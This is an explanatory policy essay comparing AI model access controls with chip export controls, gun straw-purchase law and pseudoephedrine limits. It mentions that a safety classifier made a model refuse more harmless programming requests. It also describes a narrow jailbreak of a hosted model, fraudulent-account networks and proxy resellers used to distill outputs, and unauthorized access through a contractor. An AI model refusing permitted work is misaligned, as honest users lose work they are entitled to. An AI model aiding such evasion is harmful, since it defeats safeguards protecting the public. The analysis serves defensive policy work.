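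BIS now also interprets a 2023 restriction to mean that the seller needs a license if a Chinese firm uses more than half of a data center's computing power. National Law Review criticizes BIS for treating this interpretation as if it had always applied, although companies had reasonably believed that renting this much computing power to Chinese firms was lawful. Nvidia has since told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

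BIS reviews license applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and they can approve an application with conditions. In January 2026 BIS began considering sales of the H200 to China itself case by case, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule in the Federal Register limits shipments to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires the recipient to check its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

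These controls still apply after the chips are sold, whereas in many regimes the seller's duties end with the sale. If the Malaysian data center started with no Chinese customers and took one on a year later, its operator could need a license for chips that were already installed, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This makes evasion harder, but an honest operator also has to keep checking who owns its customers.

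### Deemed exports

An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled plans for a chip factory to an Iranian colleague, BIS treats this as an export to Iran. Lawyers call it a deemed export, meaning the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS generally determines the destination country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Refugees and US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

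Employers can comply with this rule because they know who works for them and already check whether each person may legally work. A university or chip company can keep controlled plans in a restricted folder and apply for a license before adding a foreign researcher to the project. The rule covers source code, which programmers can read and change, but not the compiled program that users run. This limit matters for AI because someone who types questions into a hosted model sees neither its source code nor its weights.

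### The Entity List and end-use checks

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people who need a license for items that others in the same country could buy without one. BIS publishes the names, and anyone on the list can ask to be removed. A blocked company can get around the list by setting up a new company under a different name.

BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to any company in which listed entities own at least a 50 percent stake. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that BIS suspended the change that November, after trade talks with China, until November 10, 2026. Advanced chips have a separate safeguard, because their license requirement depends on where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this applies worldwide, according to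 Crowell & Moring (2026). The requirement therefore still applies when a Chinese company buys through a subsidiary in Singapore, though the subsidiary could evade it by hiding who owns it.

BIS can send an officer to visit a buyer before or after a shipment to check whether the buyer told the truth. These end-use checks are more useful for large machines, which are hard to hide and easy to recognize, than for chips, since the officer can confirm only that the chips were there on the day of the visit.

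### Smuggled chips

Estimates of how many controlled chips reach China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. These figures are good evidence of substantial smuggling, but the range is too wide to show whether it is growing or shrinking.

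Trade figures may also point to smuggling. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to customers in Singapore rose from 8 to 22 percent in the years after the controls began, according to a JPMorgan report described in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Nvidia stopped disclosing the figure in July 2025. But the chips may have been delivered elsewhere, since many international companies handle their invoices in Singapore. Some of the increase may also come from chips that stayed in Southeast Asian data centers, where Chinese customers used them remotely instead of smuggling them into China. Companies widely considered this legal at the time.

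Prosecutors have brought several large cases. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people who allegedly bought chips through a front company presented as a real estate business. The next month, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. His associates had relabeled some of the chips with an invented brand name. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. Supermicro was not a defendant. The indictment alleges that the defendants showed inspectors thousands of fake servers, so counting the servers at that warehouse would not have revealed the diversion.

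Other cases take years. Since 2024, the Commerce Department has been investigating whether Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips, and the Justice Department now leads the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Megaspeed says it follows the law. Senators introduced a bill in August 2026 to give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring export cases, because smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover and prosecute (IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*).

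BIS has very few people to look for the chips. When CNAS published its estimate, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia and could not regularly visit even the data centers in Malaysia. A companion to the August bill would let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time, a modest addition for a worldwide trade worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Congress may instead make the chips easier to find. The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling and is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary of the package, which includes tagging exported chips to show what country they go to. Industry executives warn that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers. Lost sales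 would be a real cost, but a chip that could reliably report its location would do more against smuggling than one officer covering a very large territory.

A developer that hosts a model knows exactly where it is but often doesn't know who is using the model, which is the opposite of BIS's problem.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

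Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Such letters take effect without a public rule. This one required a license before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

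Anthropic couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Its other models stayed available.

On June 26, another letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Its users had been without it for 19 days. Mythos 5 was still limited to selected American organizations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

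### How serious the jailbreak was

The government acted because officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. The concern would have been easy to understand if the jailbreak had given users the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, since anyone in the world with an account could have used it, including a foreign intelligence service.

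Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak method was narrow. The method consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies could hardly release new models, because nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

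Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

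If these tests are accurate, the jailbreak added very little to what attackers already had, and the worldwide restriction was disproportionate. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. It says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's summary of their view. The government may have had reasons it did not share, and it has not published any evidence that would let an outsider decide.

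Anthropic's remedy was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases. The change also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine programming, which hindered honest users who had already been affected by the outage.

A nationality rule was a poor match for this problem. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy, and the order as written didn't stop Americans from using it. The classifier blocks both. The order stopped the jailbreak while Anthropic worked on the classifier, but only because the company couldn't apply the order as written and closed the models to everyone.

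The dispute also showed that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should step in. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate jailbreaks on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A common scale would be more convincing if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

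### Whether using a model is an export

BIS has restricted software before, notably encryption in the 1990s, but its opinions that cloud services fall outside export controls counted against the June order. Cloud companies relied on three of these opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the BIS website that month. BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale).

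The June 12 letter cited two sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's regulations also let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about those agencies, but it found no precedent for using such a worry to restrict every foreigner. It is hard to see how the risk from those agencies justifies cutting off people with no connection to them, such as a lawyer in Toronto.

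The department also had to show that it has the authority to control a model. It had come closest in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). That rule left out weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. In any case, Fable 5's users never received its weights.

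The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item. A stronger argument for the government would be that a model's answers are exports. A person who asks Fable 5 for working exploit code receives something they can keep, unlike a person who rents a chip. American rules also already cover some hacking tools. But this argument would support requiring a license for dangerous answers, not for every conversation with the model.

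No court has decided the question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and its product depended on the model. It also argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

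Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". "Without evidence" goes too far, because the Amazon report existed, but the government had not made it public or let customers respond to it. Anthropic negotiated rather than challenge the order in court, which got the models back quickly but left the government's claim of authority untested for the next developer.

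The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the dispute because, as CM Trade Law explains, it would let BIS require licenses for remote access and punish violations. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, which makes the claim in the June letter look weaker. The bill was still waiting in the Senate in November, and Eastland's early December report did not list it among the chip measures headed for the defense bill.

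One of those measures, the AI Overwatch Act, now includes White House provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress could therefore approve some controls on remote computing without passing the broader act. Even that act would not clearly cover Fable 5, because BIS would still have to establish that a model is a controlled item.

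### From voluntary review to approved partners

On June 2, ten days before the export-control order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of powerful new models. Developers could let the government test a model for up to 30 days before release, mainly for hacking ability. The executive order expressly did not authorize compulsory licensing. Anthropic became subject to the export controls even though it had given officials an early look at its new models.

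OpenAI introduced the next large release, GPT-5.6, on June 26. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The government cleared a broad launch by July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

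The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review had effectively become licensing. A developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic would have good reason to comply with a "request" from the same officials. The administration reportedly completed its review framework in early August but did not publish it, so the public could not know what a model had to do to pass. The think tank also worries that a president could show favoritism, for example by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and withholding it from the other.

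The Center for American Progress is a political opponent of the administration, and it has no evidence that anyone has used the process in this way. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the law firm HSF Kramer, which has less political stake, also doubts that the review is voluntary when the government can impose export controls at the last minute. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway, since it voluntarily limits access to some models and 12 days is less than the 30 the executive order allows for testing.

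An approved-partner list is much stricter than the Entity List because it denies access to every company that isn't on it, whereas a company that isn't on the Entity List can buy most things. BIS publishes the Entity List and has a procedure for leaving it, but an organization excluded from the GPT-5.6 preview had no public criteria to meet and nobody obvious to appeal to. Exclusion may be tolerable for two weeks, but a year of it would seriously handicap a security company whose competitors were on the list.

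Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress recommends a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The government would still need to keep some details secret, such as how a working jailbreak operates, because publishing them would help attackers. It could still publish its standard, how long the restriction lasts and which office hears appeals.

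### Checking nationality

A rule about nationality is much harder for a hosted service to follow than a rule about location. A developer can use a user's internet address to estimate their location, but not to tell a French student in Chicago from her American roommate. The June order applied to the student but not her roommate, and it would also have let an American use Fable 5 from Moscow.

To follow such a rule, a developer would have to ask users for proof. An American driver's license generally shows identity but not citizenship, and only about half of Americans have a passport. A French passport wouldn't prove that its holder is a foreign person, because the usual export rules don't count a French citizen with permanent residency in the United States as one. The developer would need staff or software to check all of these documents, and would wrongly refuse some Americans who couldn't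 find their own.

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Wybitul estimated that an identity check would cost under $2 per user, so checking 100 million users could cost up to $200 million. Some users would also leave rather than upload a passport, and the company would hold a very sensitive database. HSF Kramer noticed that after the order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

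Users are even harder to identify behind business accounts. When a hospital's software sends a request through an API, the developer sees the hospital's account, not the nurse who typed the question. The developer would have to rely on the hospital to check its staff, much as a chip seller now relies on a data center to check its customers. If a supplier had built the hospital's software, another company would sit between the developer and the nurse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) therefore advises both customers and developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

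The government's exemption for Mythos 5 suggests a more practical approach. It approved whole organizations, including their foreign employees, so Anthropic did not have to sort each partner's staff by nationality. A developer could prepare for a future order by verifying the organizations that depend on its most capable models and recording where they and their owners are based. It could then keep serving those customers and suspend only the rest.

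For a restricted tier with a few hundred organizations, the developer could also record each user's nationality, because it already asks for identity documents. This would stop an honest foreign employee, but a foreign intelligence service would more likely pay an American to open the account.

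## Stopping straw purchasers and proxy buyers

A straw purchaser is someone who qualifies for access and obtains it for someone else while posing as the real buyer. An example is an American who uses her own passport to open an AI account for a foreign intelligence service. Her name, documents and citizenship are genuine, and she lies only about who the account is for.

Better identity checks don't catch this lie, because the person whose background matters never applies. The developer could compare the applicant's face with her passport, call her employer and search court records, and every result would correctly show that she qualifies.

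Several other tricks also put a controlled thing in the wrong hands, but they need different remedies.

| Arrangement | Whom the gatekeeper checks | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen identity | Someone who knows nothing about the application | The applicant's name |
| Straw purchase | A real, qualified person who takes part | Whom the thing is for |
| Shared account | A qualified person who applied for their own use | Nothing at first, but later someone else uses the account |
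| Front company | A registered company | Its real owner or business |

A live photo check can expose a stolen identity, and a search for the real owners can expose a front company, such as a money launderer's shell company or the supposed real estate business in the Florida chip-smuggling case. Neither check helps against a straw purchaser, who uses their real identity and hides only the agreement to buy for someone else.

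### The buyer's declaration

American gun law deals with this problem by making buyers state whom the gun is for. A licensed dealer must check the customer's photo ID and send their details to a national background check system, which looks for felony convictions and other disqualifications. Customers must also state on Form 4473, the federal sales form, whether they are the "actual transferee/buyer". Someone buying a gun for another person with that person's money must answer no, and the dealer then can't complete the sale.

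Someone who buys a gun as a genuine gift, or who buys one and later decides to sell it, can truthfully answer yes on the form. So if a customer hands a new pistol to his cousin the next day, he may have made a lawful gift, a lawful resale or an illegal straw purchase, depending on what the two had agreed beforehand. A dealer watching the customer sign the form usually can't tell which.

In the leading case, Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock pistol for his uncle, thinking his old police identification would get him a discount. The uncle sent him a $400 check with "Glock 19 handgun" on the memo line. Abramski claimed on the form to be the actual buyer, passed the background check and gave his uncle the gun. Federal agents found the uncle's receipt only because they were searching Abramski's home while investigating a different crime.

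Abramski argued that the law concerns only the person at the counter, and that his lie was harmless because his uncle could legally have bought the gun. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *Abramski v. United States*. In *Abramski v. United States*, Kagan (2014) wrote for the majority that if the law ignored straw purchases, the background check would be "of the wrong person" and any felon could send a friend to the shop. She reasoned that sales records would be nearly useless too. In one case she cites, a straw purchaser knew the real buyer only as "El Mano", and the military-style rifles later turned up among Mexican gang members.

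Kagan's answer to the second argument is more relevant to AI. The dealer can run a background check but the straw purchaser can't, so the law can't rely on the straw purchaser to judge whether the real buyer is eligible. An eligible buyer may also have a bad reason to stay out of the records. Kagan mentions a man who could legally buy guns but used straw purchasers to secretly build an arsenal for an attack on the government.

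Justice Scalia, who wrote the dissent, thought Congress had deliberately regulated only the person at the counter, since it had left gifts and most private resales alone. He also objected to punishing a false answer just because officials had put the question on a form. By that reasoning, he wrote, lying about one's "favorite color" could become a federal crime (ABA Journal's *Straw purchasers of guns may be prosecuted under background check law*). A straw purchase is hard to distinguish from a quick resale, but without that distinction, people barred from buying guns could avoid the background check by sending someone else.

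An AI developer can avoid the dispute about what Congress meant by defining the real user in its own terms of service. But it can't copy the question on the gun form, because professionals often work for someone else. A penetration tester who uses Claude to examine a hospital's network is acting for the hospital, as the program intends. The developer has to ask who the client is, who will type the requests and who will receive the raw answers. Anthropic has a sensible rule that a tester's client may have the finished report but may not prompt the model.

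### The 2022 offense and the trafficking data

Abramski received five years of probation. The laws he broke punish lying. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for deceiving a dealer about whether a sale is lawful and five for putting a false statement in the dealer's records. Some critics saw such cases as "mere paperwork violations" that were too weak to deter trafficking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2024).

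In June 2022 Congress made the purchase itself a crime in some circumstances. The new offense, set out in the U.S. Code's *Straw purchasing of firearms* (2023), requires prosecutors to show that the straw purchaser knew or had good reason to believe one of three things about the person they were buying for: that the law bars that person from having a gun, that they plan to use or sell it to further a felony, or that they will pass it to someone in either of those groups. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or 25 if the straw purchaser knew or had good reason to believe that someone would use the gun in a serious crime. Abramski's purchase for his uncle would not be a crime under this law, so prosecutors still need the older laws when the actual buyer seems harmless or when they can't prove what the straw purchaser knew.

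The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) surveyed its agents about trafficking investigations that began between 2017 and 2021. The agents identified at least one trafficking route in 8,373 cases. Straw purchasers appeared in 3,305 of these, or 39.5 percent, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*. Only unlicensed private dealers appeared more often, in 40.7 percent, and some cases involved both. Corrupt licensed dealers appeared in fewer than 2 percent.

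These are shares of investigations, not of all the guns criminals obtain. Agents may find straw purchases more easily than cash sales in parking lots, because a straw purchase leaves a signed form with a real name on it. But straw purchasers turned up in about 24 times as many cases as corrupt dealers, so a government that focused on catching dishonest gatekeepers would miss most of the problem.

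Straw purchasing operations are usually small. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* reports an average of about 11 guns per straw purchasing case, compared with 57 per case involving corrupt dealers. Agents linked the guns to shootings in 24 percent of the straw purchasing cases where they had this information, compared with 15 percent across all types of trafficking. About 37 percent of the traffickers whose backgrounds agents reported had no known criminal activity, which helps explain how traffickers can pass a background check.

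The Congressional Research Service reports that prosecutors had charged 80 defendants under the new offense by early 2024. That is a small number compared with the roughly 660 straw purchasing cases a year in ATF's survey, but prosecutors can still use the older laws, so it doesn't show how many straw purchasers escaped punishment.

### Cold medicine and the 9-gram limit

People who make methamphetamine from cold medicine need far more pseudoephedrine than someone with a cold does, so in 2006 Congress limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month. Pharmacies had to keep the medicine behind the counter, check customers' identification and record every sale in a logbook.

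Pharmacies could keep their logbooks on paper, and a pharmacist could see only the shop's own, so a customer could buy the full monthly amount at one pharmacy and then drive to another. Some states responded by linking the logbooks electronically. The pharmacist now gets a warning to stop the sale if it would put the customer's total purchases across the linked pharmacies over the limit. By December 2012, 19 states used such systems, according to a 2013 GAO report. Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013) reports that the largest system, which the medicine's manufacturers paid for, stopped sales of 209,000 grams in Texas. Some of those customers were presumably legitimate buyers, such as parents with several sick children.

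Illegal drug makers got around the linked systems by recruiting groups of people who each bought no more than the legal amount, a practice called smurfing. The Tennessee Comptroller (2013) describes producers paying people to do this. Each smurf is a straw purchaser who uses their real name and a genuine ID.

Suppose a producer wants 900 grams a month. Without a limit, one person could buy it all from one careless pharmacy, and the only record would be in that pharmacy's files. With a limit of 9 grams per 30 days, the producer needs 100 buyers. The daily limit means each buyer has to shop on at least three days, so the group makes at least 300 purchases. None of these purchases breaks the limit, and the electronic system approves them all.

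The limit has still forced the producer to leave a trail of purchase records. Suppose 200 honest people in the area also buy the full 9 grams every month because they have bad allergies. A search for everyone at the limit would then return 300 names, of which only a third are smurfs. But smurfs often shop together. If investigators search for people at the limit who also repeatedly bought at the same pharmacies within an hour of one another, they might get 90 of the smurfs and only 10 honest customers, such as couples who run errands together. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why linked records are useful when no purchase is suspicious on its own and the pattern isn't visible to any single pharmacy.

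The producer also has to trust 100 people. If each has a 1 percent chance per month of being arrested or talking to the police, the chance that at least one is arrested or talks in a given month is about 63 percent. Lower purchase limits would require more recruits and increase this risk, but they would also stop more honest customers from buying enough medicine.

### Whether the limits worked

Police and other officials found more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories, dump sites and caches of equipment in 2004, when states began to restrict sales. The number fell to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose above 15,000 in 2010. Officials interviewed by GAO blamed the increase on smurfing and on a new production technique that needed less pseudoephedrine.

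Electronic tracking didn't noticeably change this trend. The Tennessee Comptroller compared four states that had tracked sales for several years with other states where methamphetamine production was common, and found no difference in how laboratory numbers changed. Its follow-up (2014) found that Tennessee still had a high number of laboratories after joining the largest tracking system in 2012.

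However, these figures count only the laboratories that police found, so they would rise if tracking helped police find more. This may have happened in North Carolina, where officers broke up 168 laboratories in the first three months of electronic tracking. Officials there told Rose Hoban, a health journalist, that the system helped them find and arrest producers more quickly. The evidence doesn't show that tracking failed, but it gives little reason to think that automatically blocking individual customers is enough unless someone also looks for groups of customers working together.

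Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, so a smurf would have to deceive a doctor as well as a pharmacist. Both states then found fewer methamphetamine laboratories, and GAO concluded that the laws appeared to have contributed. But laboratory numbers had also stayed low across the West, where most states had no such law, so Oregon might have found fewer even without one.

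The effect of prescription rules on honest patients is uncertain. Pink Sheet reported that a study backed by makers of pseudoephedrine products predicted a national prescription rule would cut use of the products by 83 percent and leave about 60 million people without treatment for colds or allergies. The manufacturers would lose those sales, so they had a reason to favor a high estimate. GAO found no large increase in work for doctors and pharmacists in the two states, but had too little data to judge the effect on patients.

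### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

AI developers have encountered something like smurfing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
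| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account. A busy programmer could exceed that, so an ordinary usage limit would not have stopped the average account. As with cold medicine, the evidence was in the connections between accounts. Anthropic noticed accounts that shared payment methods, sent synchronized requests and asked for variations on the same narrow task thousands of times.

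The accusation rests mainly on analysis by Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. Anthropic reports "high confidence" in each attribution but hasn't published the underlying records. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. That makes the general claim more plausible but doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

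Anthropic doesn't say whether the names on the accounts belonged to real people. If the operators invented the names, a document check would have stopped many of the accounts. If real people lent or sold their names, they were closer to straw purchasers, and the same check would have approved the accounts. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. This should make fraudulent accounts harder to open, but some students and new companies will also have to prove more about themselves.

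The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to models that their customers can't get directly. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Stricter verification is likely to shift this market toward accounts that have passed an identity check. Fewer people can create these accounts, so each is worth more, and a reseller can afford to pay a qualified person to apply for one.

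Restricted models attract the same kind of interest, even with far fewer accounts. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had used Claude Mythos without permission, partly through the access of a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating. If the report is accurate, this was closer to account sharing than to a straw purchase, because the worker seems to have received access for a real job, so a more careful identity check would not have prevented it.

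An AI developer that hosts its model has a large advantage over a gun dealer, who never sees a gun again after selling it to a straw purchaser. The hidden user of a hosted model has to keep sending requests, either directly or through the account holder, and the developer can compare those requests with what the account holder said they would do. This comparison helps least when the hidden user needs only one or two answers.

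### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does to straw purchasing | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | Forces a large buyer to recruit more people | Honest users who need a lot |
| Waiting period | Slows the buyer and gives reviewers time | Every new user |
| Linked records | Exposes repeat buyers and groups | Sellers, in money, and everyone, in privacy |
| Duty to act on warning signs | Stops careless straw purchasers | Sellers, and honest customers who look suspicious |
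| Penalties for the straw purchaser | Makes recruits harder to find | Mainly guilty people |
| Access tied to a person or device | Makes an account harder to hand over | Users who lose or can't use the device |

**Limits** work best when misuse requires much more of a product than honest use does, as with pseudoephedrine. A general limit on requests to an AI model would have to be very low to hinder a network of 20,000 accounts, and programmers would run into it every day. A narrower limit makes more sense, such as one on how many organizations' systems one tester may examine in a month.

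A **waiting period** does little by itself, since a straw purchaser can wait as easily as anyone else. It is more useful if the developer spends the time looking for connections between applicants. Anthropic's one-year registration rule for some small security firms similarly delays anyone who creates a firm just to get access, but it also excludes honest testers whose businesses are less than a year old.

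**Linked records** are probably the best remedy for organized buying. A developer can link its own accounts fairly easily, but linking them with a competitor's is harder and more intrusive. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, which could expose a common network without revealing what ordinary customers asked. In the United States, privacy concerns have ruled out a central record of gun sales. Congress specified that the 2022 provisions don't permit a federal registry of guns or their owners, and each dealer keeps its own sales forms. A dealer must report a customer who buys two or more handguns from it within five business days, but someone who buys one at each of ten shops triggers no such report.

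Gun dealers also have a **duty to act on warning signs**, because they may not sell to anyone they have reasonable cause to believe is barred from having a gun. A dealer should be suspicious if a customer's companion chooses the pistol and hands over the cash. Group statistics are a much worse guide. According to ATF, 72 percent of the women identified as traffickers were involved as straw purchasers, but very few women who buy guns are traffickers, so a dealer who distrusted female customers would mostly be suspecting honest buyers. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake by treating every applicant from a particular country as a likely front. The reviewer should look at conduct instead, such as whether a tester can explain which client a request was for.

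**Penalties** barely burden honest users, but they deter only people who expect to be caught. The Congressional Research Service notes that straw purchases are hard to detect because they usually come to light only after the gun has reached someone else. Publicity can help with people who don't realize they are committing a crime, and ATF warns in its *Don't Lie for the Other Guy* campaign that "a favor can be a felony". An AI developer can't send anyone to prison, but it can require a signed statement about who will use the account and warn that lying will end the person's access and perhaps their employer's. That may deter a security professional with a reputation to protect, but probably not someone paid $100 to open an account.

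**Tying access to a person or device** makes accounts harder to sell. A Daybreak member who wants to sell access has to hand over the hardware key or stay involved, which makes resale slower and riskier. Repeated face checks would make resale harder still, but they would inconvenience every honest member and would not stop a member from typing in a friend's questions.

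## Banning accounts and keeping repeat abusers out

A developer that catches a straw purchaser can close the account, but the hidden user may soon return under another account or identity. This is called ban evasion, and how much a ban achieves depends largely on how hard evasion is.

### From detection to ban

If a customer starts asking an AI service for help with copies of a bank's login page, a software filter might flag the requests, or someone outside the company might warn it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that the company found after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

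Next the developer gathers evidence, because a fake login page could be for staff training. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places much suspicious activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text or modifying code. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behavior instead of judging single exchanges. Evidence from outside the chats can be more convincing than any request, as when the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

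If the evidence is ambiguous or the violation is minor, the developer can send a warning or block only the risky kind of work. A warning gives an honest customer a chance to explain, but it also lets an attacker know that someone has noticed. According to *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, Anthropic warns API customers based on the amount of violating behavior across the whole account. This seems sensible, since one API customer may serve thousands of people. In more serious cases, the developer can suspend the account during a review or ban it permanently, and the user can then appeal.

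When several accounts belong to the same operation, it is hard to decide when to ban them. Banning the first one limits the harm but warns the operator, while waiting may reveal more accounts but lets the attack continue. In 2025 Anthropic spent ten days investigating what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored attack on about thirty targets, and banned accounts as it identified them. That was probably the right choice because real victims were at risk.

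After banning an account, a developer searches for linked accounts and watches for new ones. When Anthropic banned one hacking group, it added monitoring to detect and ban related activity. In another case, Anthropic (2025) built a classifier tailored to the operation it had just removed. Such a classifier can detect the same method even when the user's name, payment card and computer are new.

### Recognizing a returning user

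Developers can compare new accounts with banned ones in several ways, and each can point to the wrong person.

| Signal | What suggests a returning user | How an honest person can match |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card or billing details | A relative or colleague uses the same card |
| Device | The same computer or browser characteristics | Someone buys a used laptop or works at a library computer |
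| Network | The same internet address | Students in a dormitory or customers of a mobile carrier share an address |
| Behavior | The same unusual tasks, wording or working hours | Classmates have the same assignment |

Two signals that link an account to a banned user are stronger evidence than one, but often by less than it seems. Colleagues at a small security firm may share a network, a company card and a line of work, so an innocent employee could match a banned coworker on all three.

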